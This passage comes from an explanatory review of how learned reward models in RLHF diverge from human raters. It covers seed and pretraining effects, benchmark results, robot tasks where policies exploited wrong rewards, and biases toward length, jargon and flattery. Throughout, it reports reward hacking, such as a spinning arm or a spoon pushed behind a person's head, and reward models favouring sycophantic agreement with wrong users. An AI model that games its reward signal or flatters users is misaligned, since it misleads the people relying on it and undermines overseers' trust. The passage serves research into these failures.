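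Both guarantees require a network that can represent the rater's function or approximate it as closely as needed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) assumes that the network generally can't. Unlimited data then lead to the best available approximation on the training distribution, and a different distribution would have a different best approximation. Suppose raters like answers more as they grow to 300 words and less after that, but the model can only learn a straight-line relationship. It would learn that longer is better if trained on answers of 100 to 300 words, and that shorter is better if trained on answers of 300 to 500 words. Large networks are far more flexible, so it is an empirical question how much this matters for them once the policy starts writing responses unlike those that people rated.

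### What seeds and pretraining contribute

A language-model reward model gets most of its initial weights from a pretrained model. Only the new final layer starts out random, as *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) describes. A random seed, a number that fixes the computer's random choices, determines that layer's initial weights and often the order of the data. Two developers with the same data and pretrained model can therefore get different reward models if they use different seeds.

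In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models differ when only their random seeds change. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. From each language model they trained five reward models, again with different seeds, for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully, and judging whether a summary is faithful to its source. The 25 reward models for each task and size had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points.

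Their choices among new responses differed much more. Eisenstein and colleagues had a policy write 16 responses to a prompt and let each reward model choose the best. For summaries and helpful answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time, at every model size. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, since several of the 16 could be almost equally good. But when one reward model chose a response, models from other pretraining runs scored it significantly lower than models from the same run did, and the gap remained in the larger models. Since all 25 reward models had learned from the same human choices, those choices can't have been enough to determine which response was best.

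Scores vary even among reward models built on the same pretrained model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment with ten reward models, all built on Google's Gemma 2B and trained on the same preference dataset. The gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses varied substantially across models, so the scores didn't differ only by a constant, which would have been harmless. The models may still have differed only in how widely they spread their scores. In that case they would rank responses in the same order but predict different choice frequencies.

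The choice of pretrained model has a more systematic effect. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on either Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom". Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models tended to favour words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models words about relationships. The underlying language models showed the same difference before any reward training, in the probabilities they assigned to these words.

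To isolate the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap. Even with that much data, reward models built on Qwen, another family of language models, still differed from both. A striking gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, but their method deliberately preserved some of the original language model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

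This resembles the correctness-and-length example, where gradient descent keeps whatever imbalance it starts with unless a comparison corrects it. Preference datasets presumably contain few one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, so the comparisons have little direct effect on how those answers are scored. Raters may well have no settled preference between love and freedom. But if two models trained on the same choices rank the same words differently, at most one can match the raters' ranking.

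Pretraining can also fill these gaps well. A language model that already represents whether an answer is correct might start closer to the last row of the table than to the first. Without an advantage like this, it would be hard to explain how developers get usable reward models from tens of thousands of comparisons. But developers usually can't tell from the training loss whether pretraining filled the gaps well.

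### Agreement with raters on familiar data

RewardBench 2, the best-known recent test of reward models, mostly measures agreement with labels that are closer to the intended criterion than to any rater's choices. Malik and colleagues built it from 1,865 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. In five of its six parts, the reward model has to score the one good response above three bad ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Programs check whether responses follow precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u, and two language models judge factual accuracy. A reward model that perfectly copied the contractor who prefers the reassuring answer about ibuprofen would lose points for that preference.

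The highest-scoring model in Malik and colleagues' results, one of the Skywork series, averaged 84.1 out of 100:

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Score of the top model |
|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 98.4 |
| Safety | 96.7 |
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 |
| Ties | 81.2 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 |

The ties category uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well, the model must score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores, so the category tests the distances between scores as well as their order. The 66.3% figure for precise instructions is lower than it would be on a two-way test, because the model must rank the good response above three bad ones. If its errors on the three were independent, 66.3% would correspond to about 87% accuracy on single comparisons.

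Small differences in these scores can come from the seed. When *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained the same reward model with five seeds, the overall RewardBench 2 score varied by about 0.011, but one component varied by 0.072. The paper concludes that how well a reward model distinguishes subtle differences in preference depends heavily on its random starting point. A good score also doesn't guarantee a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. Malik and colleagues found their newer benchmark to be a better guide, but results could still be much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different families of language model.

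Tests against actual human choices are hard to interpret because people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted labelers' choices about as often as the labelers agreed with one another, but a model can do that and still have more to learn. On the Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy. A larger model trained on the same comparisons reached 79.5%, so the smaller models had not reached the limit set by inconsistent raters. On helpful answers, the larger model raised accuracy only from 69.2% to 71.5%, which could mean that the models were approaching the limit or that size didn't help with what they were missing.

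*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, AAAI 2025) examined where a reward model disagrees with human feedback. It used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, with 160,800 pairs of responses that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, and tested a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant before and after training on it. The model scored the human's choice higher in 57% of pairs before this training and in 74% after. The paper calls the remaining 26%, in which the trained model favoured the response the human had rejected, "alignment resistance". In 18% of all pairs, the model disagreed with the human both before and after. In another 8%, it agreed before this training but not after.

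The 26% disagreement rate doesn't by itself show that training failed, even though the model had already seen these comparisons in training. If raters would split 74 to 26 on every pair, a reward model that had recovered their rule exactly would still disagree with 26% of the recorded choices. Revel and colleagues found signs that many pairs were close. They had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, label each response as helpful or not and harmless or not, and in 73% of pairs these labels gave no reason to prefer either response. The reward model was also more likely to disagree with the human when the rejected response had good qualities, such as being harmless, or the chosen one had bad qualities, such as sexually explicit content. One would expect this from a model that had learned the general tendency in the data but not the exceptions.

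Some of the exceptions may have been part of the raters' rule. When GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, it agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model also agreed with it, but in only 34% of the pairs where both disagreed with it. The human choices in the second group may have been mistakes that two independently trained models both avoided. Or the two models may have learned the same standard of helpfulness in pretraining, one that differs from the raters'. Revel and colleagues consider both explanations and say they couldn't test the influence of pretraining without access to the data. They also found that the reward model was somewhat sensitive to style. When they used a language model to reword a random 1% of the pairs without changing the meaning, the reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%.

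Collecting several independent ratings of each pair would help separate these explanations. If most raters agree with the reward model, the recorded choice was probably a slip. If most repeat the recorded choice, the reward model has missed part of their rule.

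## Where do learned reward models differ from raters outside the training data?

Checking a reward model against human raters in every situation is hard because people disagree and nobody can look up the function they use. Some researchers therefore replace the human rater with a program that applies a reward function they wrote. They train a reward model on the program's choices and can then compare it with the function they wrote in any situation, including ones not in the training data.

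### Simulated robots with a known reward

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) compared learned rewards with true ones in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers recorded 324 attempts by a well-trained policy, with anything from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones. They used the true reward function to label the better attempt in each of the 52,326 possible pairs, and trained a reward network on these labels. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

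| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on held-out pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward | Learned reward's scores for the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% | 45 and 3 |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% | 277 and 124 |
| Itch Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% | 17 and 10 |

In every task, the learned reward gives the worse policy the higher score. The training algorithm therefore optimized the reward it was given, so poor reinforcement learning can't explain these failures.

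In Feeding, most of the recorded attempts brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. As the spoon's distance in front of the mouth falls from 20 cm to 10 to 0, the true reward rises, and so does any function that simply increases as the distance falls. At −10 cm, behind the mouth, the true reward has dropped again, while the simpler function has continued to rise. The data contained few such positions, so the comparisons barely distinguished the two functions, much as the pairs in the correctness-and-length example couldn't separate those features. The trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

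The Reacher arm folded up and spun. The learned reward correctly ranked an arm that only folded below one that touched the target, but it gave a much higher reward to an arm that folded and spun fast. Saliency maps, which show how much the predicted reward would change if each input changed slightly, revealed that the predicted reward rose a little with joint speed, because speed and true reward were slightly correlated in the recorded attempts. This small weight made little difference at the speeds in those attempts, but a spinning arm moves much faster, so the same weight gives it a large reward.

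Tien and colleagues also measured how far the learned rewards were from the true ones, using a distance called EPIC. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores differences that can't affect which policy is best, but it depends on the situations used to measure it. In one comparison, a large network was closer to the true reward than a small one on the recorded attempts (0.21 against 0.23), but further from it in the situations that the trained policies visited (0.71 against 0.60).

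Rating errors had a similar effect. When the program made random Bradley–Terry mistakes in Feeding, the learned reward was closer to the true one on the recorded attempts than a reward learned from error-free choices, but further from it in the states the policies reached. Given unlimited data, the rate of such mistakes can be used to work out how far apart two outputs are in reward, but with these finite datasets the mistakes made the policies much worse while accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high. The policy in Feeding also moved further from the recorded behaviour, with an estimated Kullback–Leibler divergence of 13.2 with errors and 4.7 without. In Reacher, errors increased the divergence with a medium-sized dataset and slightly reduced it with a large one.

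Irrelevant inputs were part of the problem. The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the force the arm uses, but the network also received the joints' angles and speeds. Removing these inputs greatly improved the policy. The same step didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which is relevant. A chatbot developer couldn't remove length this way either, because a reward model that reads a response necessarily has access to its length.

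Missing inputs can do as much damage. In another Feeding experiment, the researchers withheld all information about the food from the reward model. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, succeeding 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had the full information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without any information about the food. The robot could therefore do the task without that information, but the reward model couldn't learn the task from choices that depended on it.

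Itch Scratching poses a different problem. A scratch requires contact with the right spot, some movement since the last contact and limited force. The reward model had all the inputs needed to detect one, but it still failed, even with more data, a larger network, error-free choices and no irrelevant inputs. It did far better once the researchers added one input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

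Adding comparisons helped some tasks more than others. Increasing the number from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher. In a fourth task, HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot has to run, the larger datasets largely fixed the problem with the learned reward. Tien and colleagues think this is because the true reward is simple and depends almost entirely on forward speed.

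### Training a second agent

Reward models learned for HalfCheetah can still fail a stricter test. Christiano and colleagues' method trains the policy and the reward model together, and researchers usually report that policy's performance. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues instead froze the finished reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. They again used a known reward function to make the choices.

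The first policy can succeed despite two kinds of error in the final reward model. First, the model can be wrong about behaviour this policy never tries, since new comparisons can correct the score whenever the policy drifts towards behaviour that the model overrates. Second, the model can be poor at ranking bad attempts, because the policy keeps what it learned from earlier versions of the model. By the end the policy can already run, so the final version only needs to distinguish good running from slightly better running. A new policy can't run yet, so it needs a reward model that can rank bad attempts.

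McKinney and colleagues varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of comparisons, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. They repeated this ten times at each setting and trained five new policies on each finished reward model. When the first policy trained longer, it ran better, but the new policies ran worse. In a typical dataset from the longest training runs, nearly all the clips showed good running, while the shortest training runs gave a much more even spread of quality. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned fine distinctions among good clips at the expense of the early stages of learning to run, though they did not test this directly.

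They found a second kind of failure in a grid with two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, where the true reward is for staying in the inner room. The first policy usually stayed there, so the data included little from the outer room, and the network gave some squares in that room mistakenly high scores. Some new policies trained on this reward did much better than the first policy, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first. The networks had made different errors in the outer room, so averaging partly cancelled them out. Training the first policy for longer made no significant difference here, so the HalfCheetah failure probably has another cause.

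These tasks are small and have simple rewards, and McKinney and colleagues say they don't know whether the same causes operate at a larger scale. But chatbot developers routinely train a policy on an already finished reward model, as the new-policy test does. In 2025, Malik and colleagues found that results can be much worse when the policy and the reward model come from different families of language model, which suggests that it still matters which model's outputs a reward model learned from.

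### Language models on unfamiliar questions

Pretraining gives a language-model reward model a large advantage over the robots' networks, which started from random weights. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested how far this advantage extends to unfamiliar instructions. They trained reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, in 69 combinations. Each pair of responses had one that followed the instruction and one that didn't, so guessing would be right half the time. ChatGPT wrote much of the material, and the correct response was the one that followed the instruction, even if a human rater might have preferred the other.

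Their main model, built on Meta's LLaMA-30B, generalized to some data surprisingly different from its training data. After training on Python programming problems, it judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. After training on easy visual puzzles presented as text, it got about 75% on much harder ones. It also did almost as well on a version of Python with altered syntax as if it had trained on that version.

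The reward model did much worse on tests designed to separate following instructions from things that usually accompany it. One prompt asked for the name of an animal that barks and told the responder not to use capitals, even though capitals would earn them $100. The reward model tended to score the response in capitals higher. It also gave higher scores to answers that repeated common human misconceptions, and to accurate answers when the instructions asked for inaccurate ones.

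Many of these mistakes favoured the response that read more like ordinary internet text, as measured by the probability the original language model assigned to it. Clymer and colleagues compared the reward model with a rule that always picks the more probable response. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of the test pairs, but it picked the response that followed the instruction, as it had been trained to do, on only 66%.

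The training data doesn't seem to be the main reason the reward model shares the crude rule's mistakes. Good responses are usually the more probable ones, but the reward model was only slightly more likely to share those mistakes when the rule had worked well on its training data. Clymer and colleagues suggest that training instead picks up whichever features were already prominent after pretraining, though they call their own evidence for this weak. Christian and colleagues' 2026 experiments with Llama and Gemma have since given stronger evidence that preferences from pretraining can persist in the reward model.

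Larger models did better when the subject changed, but on average no better on the tests designed to make them fail. Adding a few examples of the new kind often helped more than using a larger model. Replacing six of the 650 training examples in this way was enough to fix many of the failures. A developer can therefore fix a problem such as the offer of $100 with a few examples, but only after foreseeing it. Length was an exception. A reward model trained on pairs in which the better response was always shorter learned to choose short responses, and it still did so when 10% of the pairs were changed to contradict that pattern. Its training loss was close to zero by then, so it may have memorised the exceptions.

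### Two functions from the same comparisons

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on people's choices, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It relies on a fact about the KL penalty. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is its score, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. We can run this backwards and read a score off any trained policy:

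r = β × ln( probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting model )

This score is correct up to a constant for each prompt, and comparisons can't determine that constant anyway. With β at 0.03, a response's score rises by 0.07 when the response becomes ten times as likely. DPO adjusts the policy until these implicit scores fit the human choices, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as an ordinary reward model. In theory the two methods can represent the same function.

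In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary and implicit reward models differ in accuracy on unfamiliar data. They trained both kinds on each of three preference datasets, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the two kinds performed about equally well, with the ordinary model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On pairs from five other datasets, the ordinary model was more accurate in over 90% of them. The implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most.

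Lin and colleagues then used the ordinary reward model and the implicit scores to label fresh responses for further training. After two rounds, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model's labels had a length-adjusted win rate of 13.9% against GPT-4, compared with 11.1% for the policy trained on the implicit scores' labels. It is unclear why the implicit scores generalise worse, though one conjecture is that learning to write a good response is harder than learning to recognise one. These results are for small models from 2024, but they bear on whether reward models recover the raters' rule, because the two functions would have looked equally close to that rule in a test on familiar data.

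### Length and formatting

Clymer and colleagues designed their hardest tests to expose errors, but a mistaken preference for length or formatting also affects ordinary use, because both vary in almost everything a chatbot writes. Raters themselves lean towards longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer response would match 57% of people's choices on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. It also reports that RLHF greatly enlarges a slight skew towards longer answers in the data.

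The best recent reward models no longer consistently favour length, and some penalise it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the one then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. On school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer of about 180 words with two correct ones, of about 170 and 480 words. The oldest model, from 2023, did no better than chance when the correct answer was short but usually chose it when it was long. Several of the newer models preferred the wrong answer more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

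RM-Bench, another test, changes the style of right and wrong answers independently. Its Hard setting pairs a plain correct answer with a longer, more heavily formatted wrong one, and its Easy setting does the reverse. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models are close to chance on the Hard setting. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives figures for one reward model with and without attempts to correct it:

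| Training | Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 42.0% | 74.0 |
| With the paper's correction | 74.0% | 54.3% | 72.5 |
| With a correction for length alone | 46.3% | 72.0% | 64.6 |

With ordinary training, the reward model chose the wrong answer more than half the time when that answer was better presented. The one run that corrected only for length produced a model with the opposite preference.

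All these tests judge reward models by correctness. A hurried rater might also prefer a long, neatly formatted wrong answer, so the tests alone don't show that the models depart from the rule raters use. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a dataset that comes closer to testing this. It contains Chatbot Arena votes in which people preferred one answer over another that was at least 1.3 times as long and at least as heavily formatted.

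### Asking people about the same pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. A language model rewrote responses to make them longer, turn them into lists, add jargon, flatter the user or make them vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, people compared 100 rewritten responses with plainer versions. Three people judged each pair, and the majority view counted. Four reward models, all trained on a widely used preference dataset called Skywork, scored the same pairs.

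On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of raters on 39.4% of pairs, but the rate varied greatly by feature. It was only about 13% for lists, which people liked as much as the models did, and more than half for jargon and vagueness. Random choices would produce disagreement on about half the pairs, so noise among the raters can't explain a rate above that. On jargon and vagueness, the models tended to favour wording that people rejected.

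The Skywork data may explain the reward models' preference for jargon. When only one of two responses contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. This slight preference corresponds to a gap of 0.18 in Bradley–Terry scores and may have arisen because knowledgeable answers use more technical terms. But a reward model that adds 0.18 for jargon will score the jargon-filled version higher in every pair that differs in nothing else. Counting how often a model prefers one version can therefore make a weak preference look strong. The Skywork data doesn't explain why the people in the study tended to prefer the version without jargon. They may have disliked jargon once nothing else distinguished the responses, or their tastes may have differed from those reflected in the Skywork data.

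Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether the data were responsible by training the models further on pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature. Disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but by only 3 for length. It rose from 41% to 44% for flattery, because the models had already favoured flattery slightly less often than people did.

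### Flattery and agreement

Flattery is a doubtful example of reward models differing from raters. In one study, people chose the flattering response about half the time, and the reward models did so at a similar rate, though often on different pairs of responses. General-purpose language models, which some developers now use in place of human raters, chose the flattering response 75% to 85% of the time when asked to judge.

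Reward models can also favor responses that agree with a user who is wrong. Fein and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that each reward model answered correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models switched to a response agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. The four newer models switched less often than the oldest, but one of them still did so 58% of the time. This test also compared the models' choices with the correct answer, not with raters' choices. A rater who didn't know the answer might well have agreed with the user too.

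The researchers also tried to remove this tendency from inside the networks. For each bias, they averaged the activity in a network's final layer over responses that had the feature and over responses that lacked it. They then removed the part of each response's activity that lay along the direction from one average to the other. This worked reasonably well for length, with almost no loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. For agreement, the method couldn't reduce deference to mistaken users without side effects such as less support for users who were right. The network apparently represents these two kinds of agreement in much the same way.

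### Particular phrases

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 forum post, looked for the words and phrases that change the score of a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on Anthropic's public preference data. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as web addresses. The post measured how the score changed when features were switched off one at a time, then edited responses to check the effect.

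Some of the results were odd. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a plain statement that Paris is the capital of France raised its score considerably, as did having the assistant say that it was wrong and the user was right. Web addresses lowered the score. On another prompt, the intended answer, "I don't know", scored below both an irrelevant remark about Paris and a "yo mama" joke.

Features for famous people's names and film titles also seemed to affect the score, but they failed the check because editing names into or out of a response didn't change the score as expected. The author came to think that these features respond to items in a list. The features that passed the check explained only part of the differences in score, and they came from the 2,000 pairs on which the model's preferences were strongest.

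A commenter on the post counted how often two of these phrases appeared in just one response of a training pair:

| Text | Only in the preferred response | Only in the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a web address ("https://") | 199 | 940 |
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 |

Raters had rejected the response with the web address 83% of the time, perhaps because the link was fake or the answer was poor in other ways. We can't tell which from the counts. As the commenter pointed out, the model may also score responses like those it was trained on more sensibly than the artificial ones in the post.

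The model in the post was weak even for its time, and its author doubted that a better one would have such crude preferences. But later reward models have also penalized expressions of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers and found that all five of their reward models scored a confident wrong answer above a hesitant wrong one. When only the correct answer was hesitant, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Part of this bias may come from the raters, who rejected the response containing "I don't know" in 58% of the pairs that the commenter counted.

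## What happens when a system is optimised against a slightly wrong reward model?

A reward model that is slightly wrong about every output affects a policy trained on it very differently from one that is badly wrong about a few. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes this point in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a written dialogue with Eli Tyre. He claims that Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is about generalisation rather than approximation. In his view, an approximate reward model causes no trouble if it is roughly right everywhere, and the danger comes from regions where it is far off.

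A short proof supports him. Suppose the reward model's score for every output is within e points of the rater's own score. Call the rater's favourite output A and the reward model's favourite B. Then:

- rater's score for B ≥ model's score for B − e
- model's score for B ≥ model's score for A
- model's score for A ≥ rater's score for A − e

Together these show that the rater's score for B is at least the rater's score for A minus 2e. A policy that always writes the response the model scores highest therefore loses at most 2e in the rater's score, however hard developers train it. If e is 0.5, B is at most one point worse than A, and a Bradley–Terry rater would still choose it over A at least 27% of the time. With a KL penalty, the same limit applies to the rater's score minus the penalty, because the penalty doesn't depend on which function supplies the scores.

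The condition is stricter than necessary. Wentworth notes that the errors can sometimes be larger where both functions give very low scores. If the rater would score an answer −10 and the reward model scores it −50, a policy that maximises either function won't write that answer.

Tyre wasn't convinced at first. When he was 20, he set himself a daily page target and drifted towards easier books. He saw this as a failure of approximation, because page count was only a rough proxy for what he wanted from reading. Judging by the proof, he and Wentworth seem to have been describing the same thing. Page count greatly overstates the value of easy books, so e is large, even if page count was a reasonable measure for the books he used to choose.

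### One bad answer in a million

Ordinary training limits a reward model's average error, but its error on an individual output can still be large. Suppose a chatbot has a million possible answers to a prompt and starts out equally likely to give any of them. The rater's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The reward model matches the rater exactly on 999,999 answers but gives 100 to the remaining answer, which the rater would score 0. Its average error across all the answers is 0.0001.

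How much this error matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. With 16 samples, the worthless answer turns up about 16 times in a million, whereas full optimisation produces it every time.

| Use of the reward model | Average score from the rater | Chance of the worthless answer |
|---|---|---|
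| None (starting model) | 5.0 | 0.0001% |
| Best of 16 | 9.4 | 0.0016% |
| Best of 1,000,000 | 3.7 | 63% |
| Training with a KL penalty of weight 10 | 5.7 | 1.3% |
| Training with a KL penalty of weight 5 | 0.04 | 99.3% |
| Training with no penalty | 0 | 100% |

The KL penalty does poorly here because the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/weight). A weight of 10 keeps the worthless answer rare, but it also prevents most of the improvement the accurate scores could have brought. At a weight of 5, the policy gives the worthless answer almost every time because of its score of 100. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a score of 100 has no more effect than a score of 10.1.

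### Low error without low regret

Lukas and his co-authors prove general versions of this example. They measure regret on a scale from 0, for the best policy, to 1, for the worst, and the reward model's error as a fraction of the range of true rewards. They call a training distribution safe if optimising every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit.

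When the data cover every input, the tolerable ε is proportional to the probability of the rarest input, and this guarantee can provably be improved by at most a factor of √2. In the example of a million answers, keeping regret below 0.1 would require an average error below one ten-millionth of the range of scores.

In practice, a developer has to accept some achievable ε. A distribution is unsafe whenever there is a bad policy whose outputs have a total probability below ε in the data. The proof constructs a reward model that gives those outputs very high scores and is right about everything else. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no outputs in common, no training distribution is safe. With a tolerance of 1%, a hundred styles of harmful answer are enough to rule out a safe distribution. Their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one style must have a probability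 of 1% or less. Collecting more data on one style leaves a smaller share of the distribution for the others.

Training can be regularised by penalising the policy for moving away from a reference policy. In that case, if every input can appear in the data and the reference policy isn't already optimal under the penalised reward, a small enough error in the reward model guarantees that the trained policy will be better than the reference policy, though not necessarily good. The negative result still holds, but with a lower probability threshold that depends on the strength of the penalty. For RLHF with a KL penalty, the data are provably unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad response that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to write. Language models probably meet this condition, since almost all possible responses have a tiny probability.

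The KL penalty gives limited protection against errors on rare responses, because it grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity. Suppose the starting model writes a bad response once in a billion times and the penalty has a weight of 1. If the reward model mistakenly scores that response about 21 points above the others, the trained policy will write it roughly half the time. This mistake adds only 0.00000002 to the reward model's average error on the starting model's responses.

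Since these are worst-case results, only experiments can show how often training goes wrong in this way.

### Quality rises, then falls

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI observed this with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using a dataset of about 65,000 comparisons. With moderate optimisation, people preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. As the researchers loosened the KL penalty further, people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell, while the reward model continued to predict improvement. The most heavily optimised policy wrote garbled, misspelt complaints and used much the same phrases for posts about unrelated problems.

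Collecting enough human judgements to map this curve in detail is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, and then optimised policies against these models. At each stage they measured the gold model's score, which they treated as the true score.

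They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. The true score R, counted from zero at the start, followed two simple formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how steeply the true score rises at first, and β sets how quickly further optimisation lowers it. With best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is a gain of 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples. Halving β to 0.1 would double the peak gain and allow four times the divergence before the true score fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using experiments with up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000. Its predictions held, which is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the data afterwards.

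Larger reward models had smaller values of β and higher peaks. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data raised the true score substantially, while going through the same data four times did not raise it.

The larger policy wasn't noticeably better at finding the reward model's mistakes. It had 6 billion parameters, and it started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimisation. But its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its learned and true scores was about the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes, and they warn that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model might not follow their curves.

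Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same result. A divergence of 10 can therefore represent very heavy optimisation for best-of-n sampling but light optimisation for reinforcement learning. The two methods looked much more alike when compared by the reward model's own score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in the true score mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Random noise alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. The true score then rises by half as much as the learned score, but further optimisation always raises it.

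Their gold model both produces the labels and judges the result, so the experiment measures how far a reward model departs from the rating rule. It can't detect damage from the other gap that matters in real training, the one between the ratings and what people want. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

### What newer studies add

The models in those experiments are now several generations old, but the pattern has reappeared with newer methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. The study used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true score, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for length changed the curve but didn't stop the eventual decline,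 and may have made it worse.

The most recent work asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from a simple mathematical model. The true scores of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of the responses is relevant to any given prompt. A policy has learned from M comparisons and can move a KL divergence of at most K from a starting policy that knows nothing about the scores. They prove that

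gain in true score ≤ σ × √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

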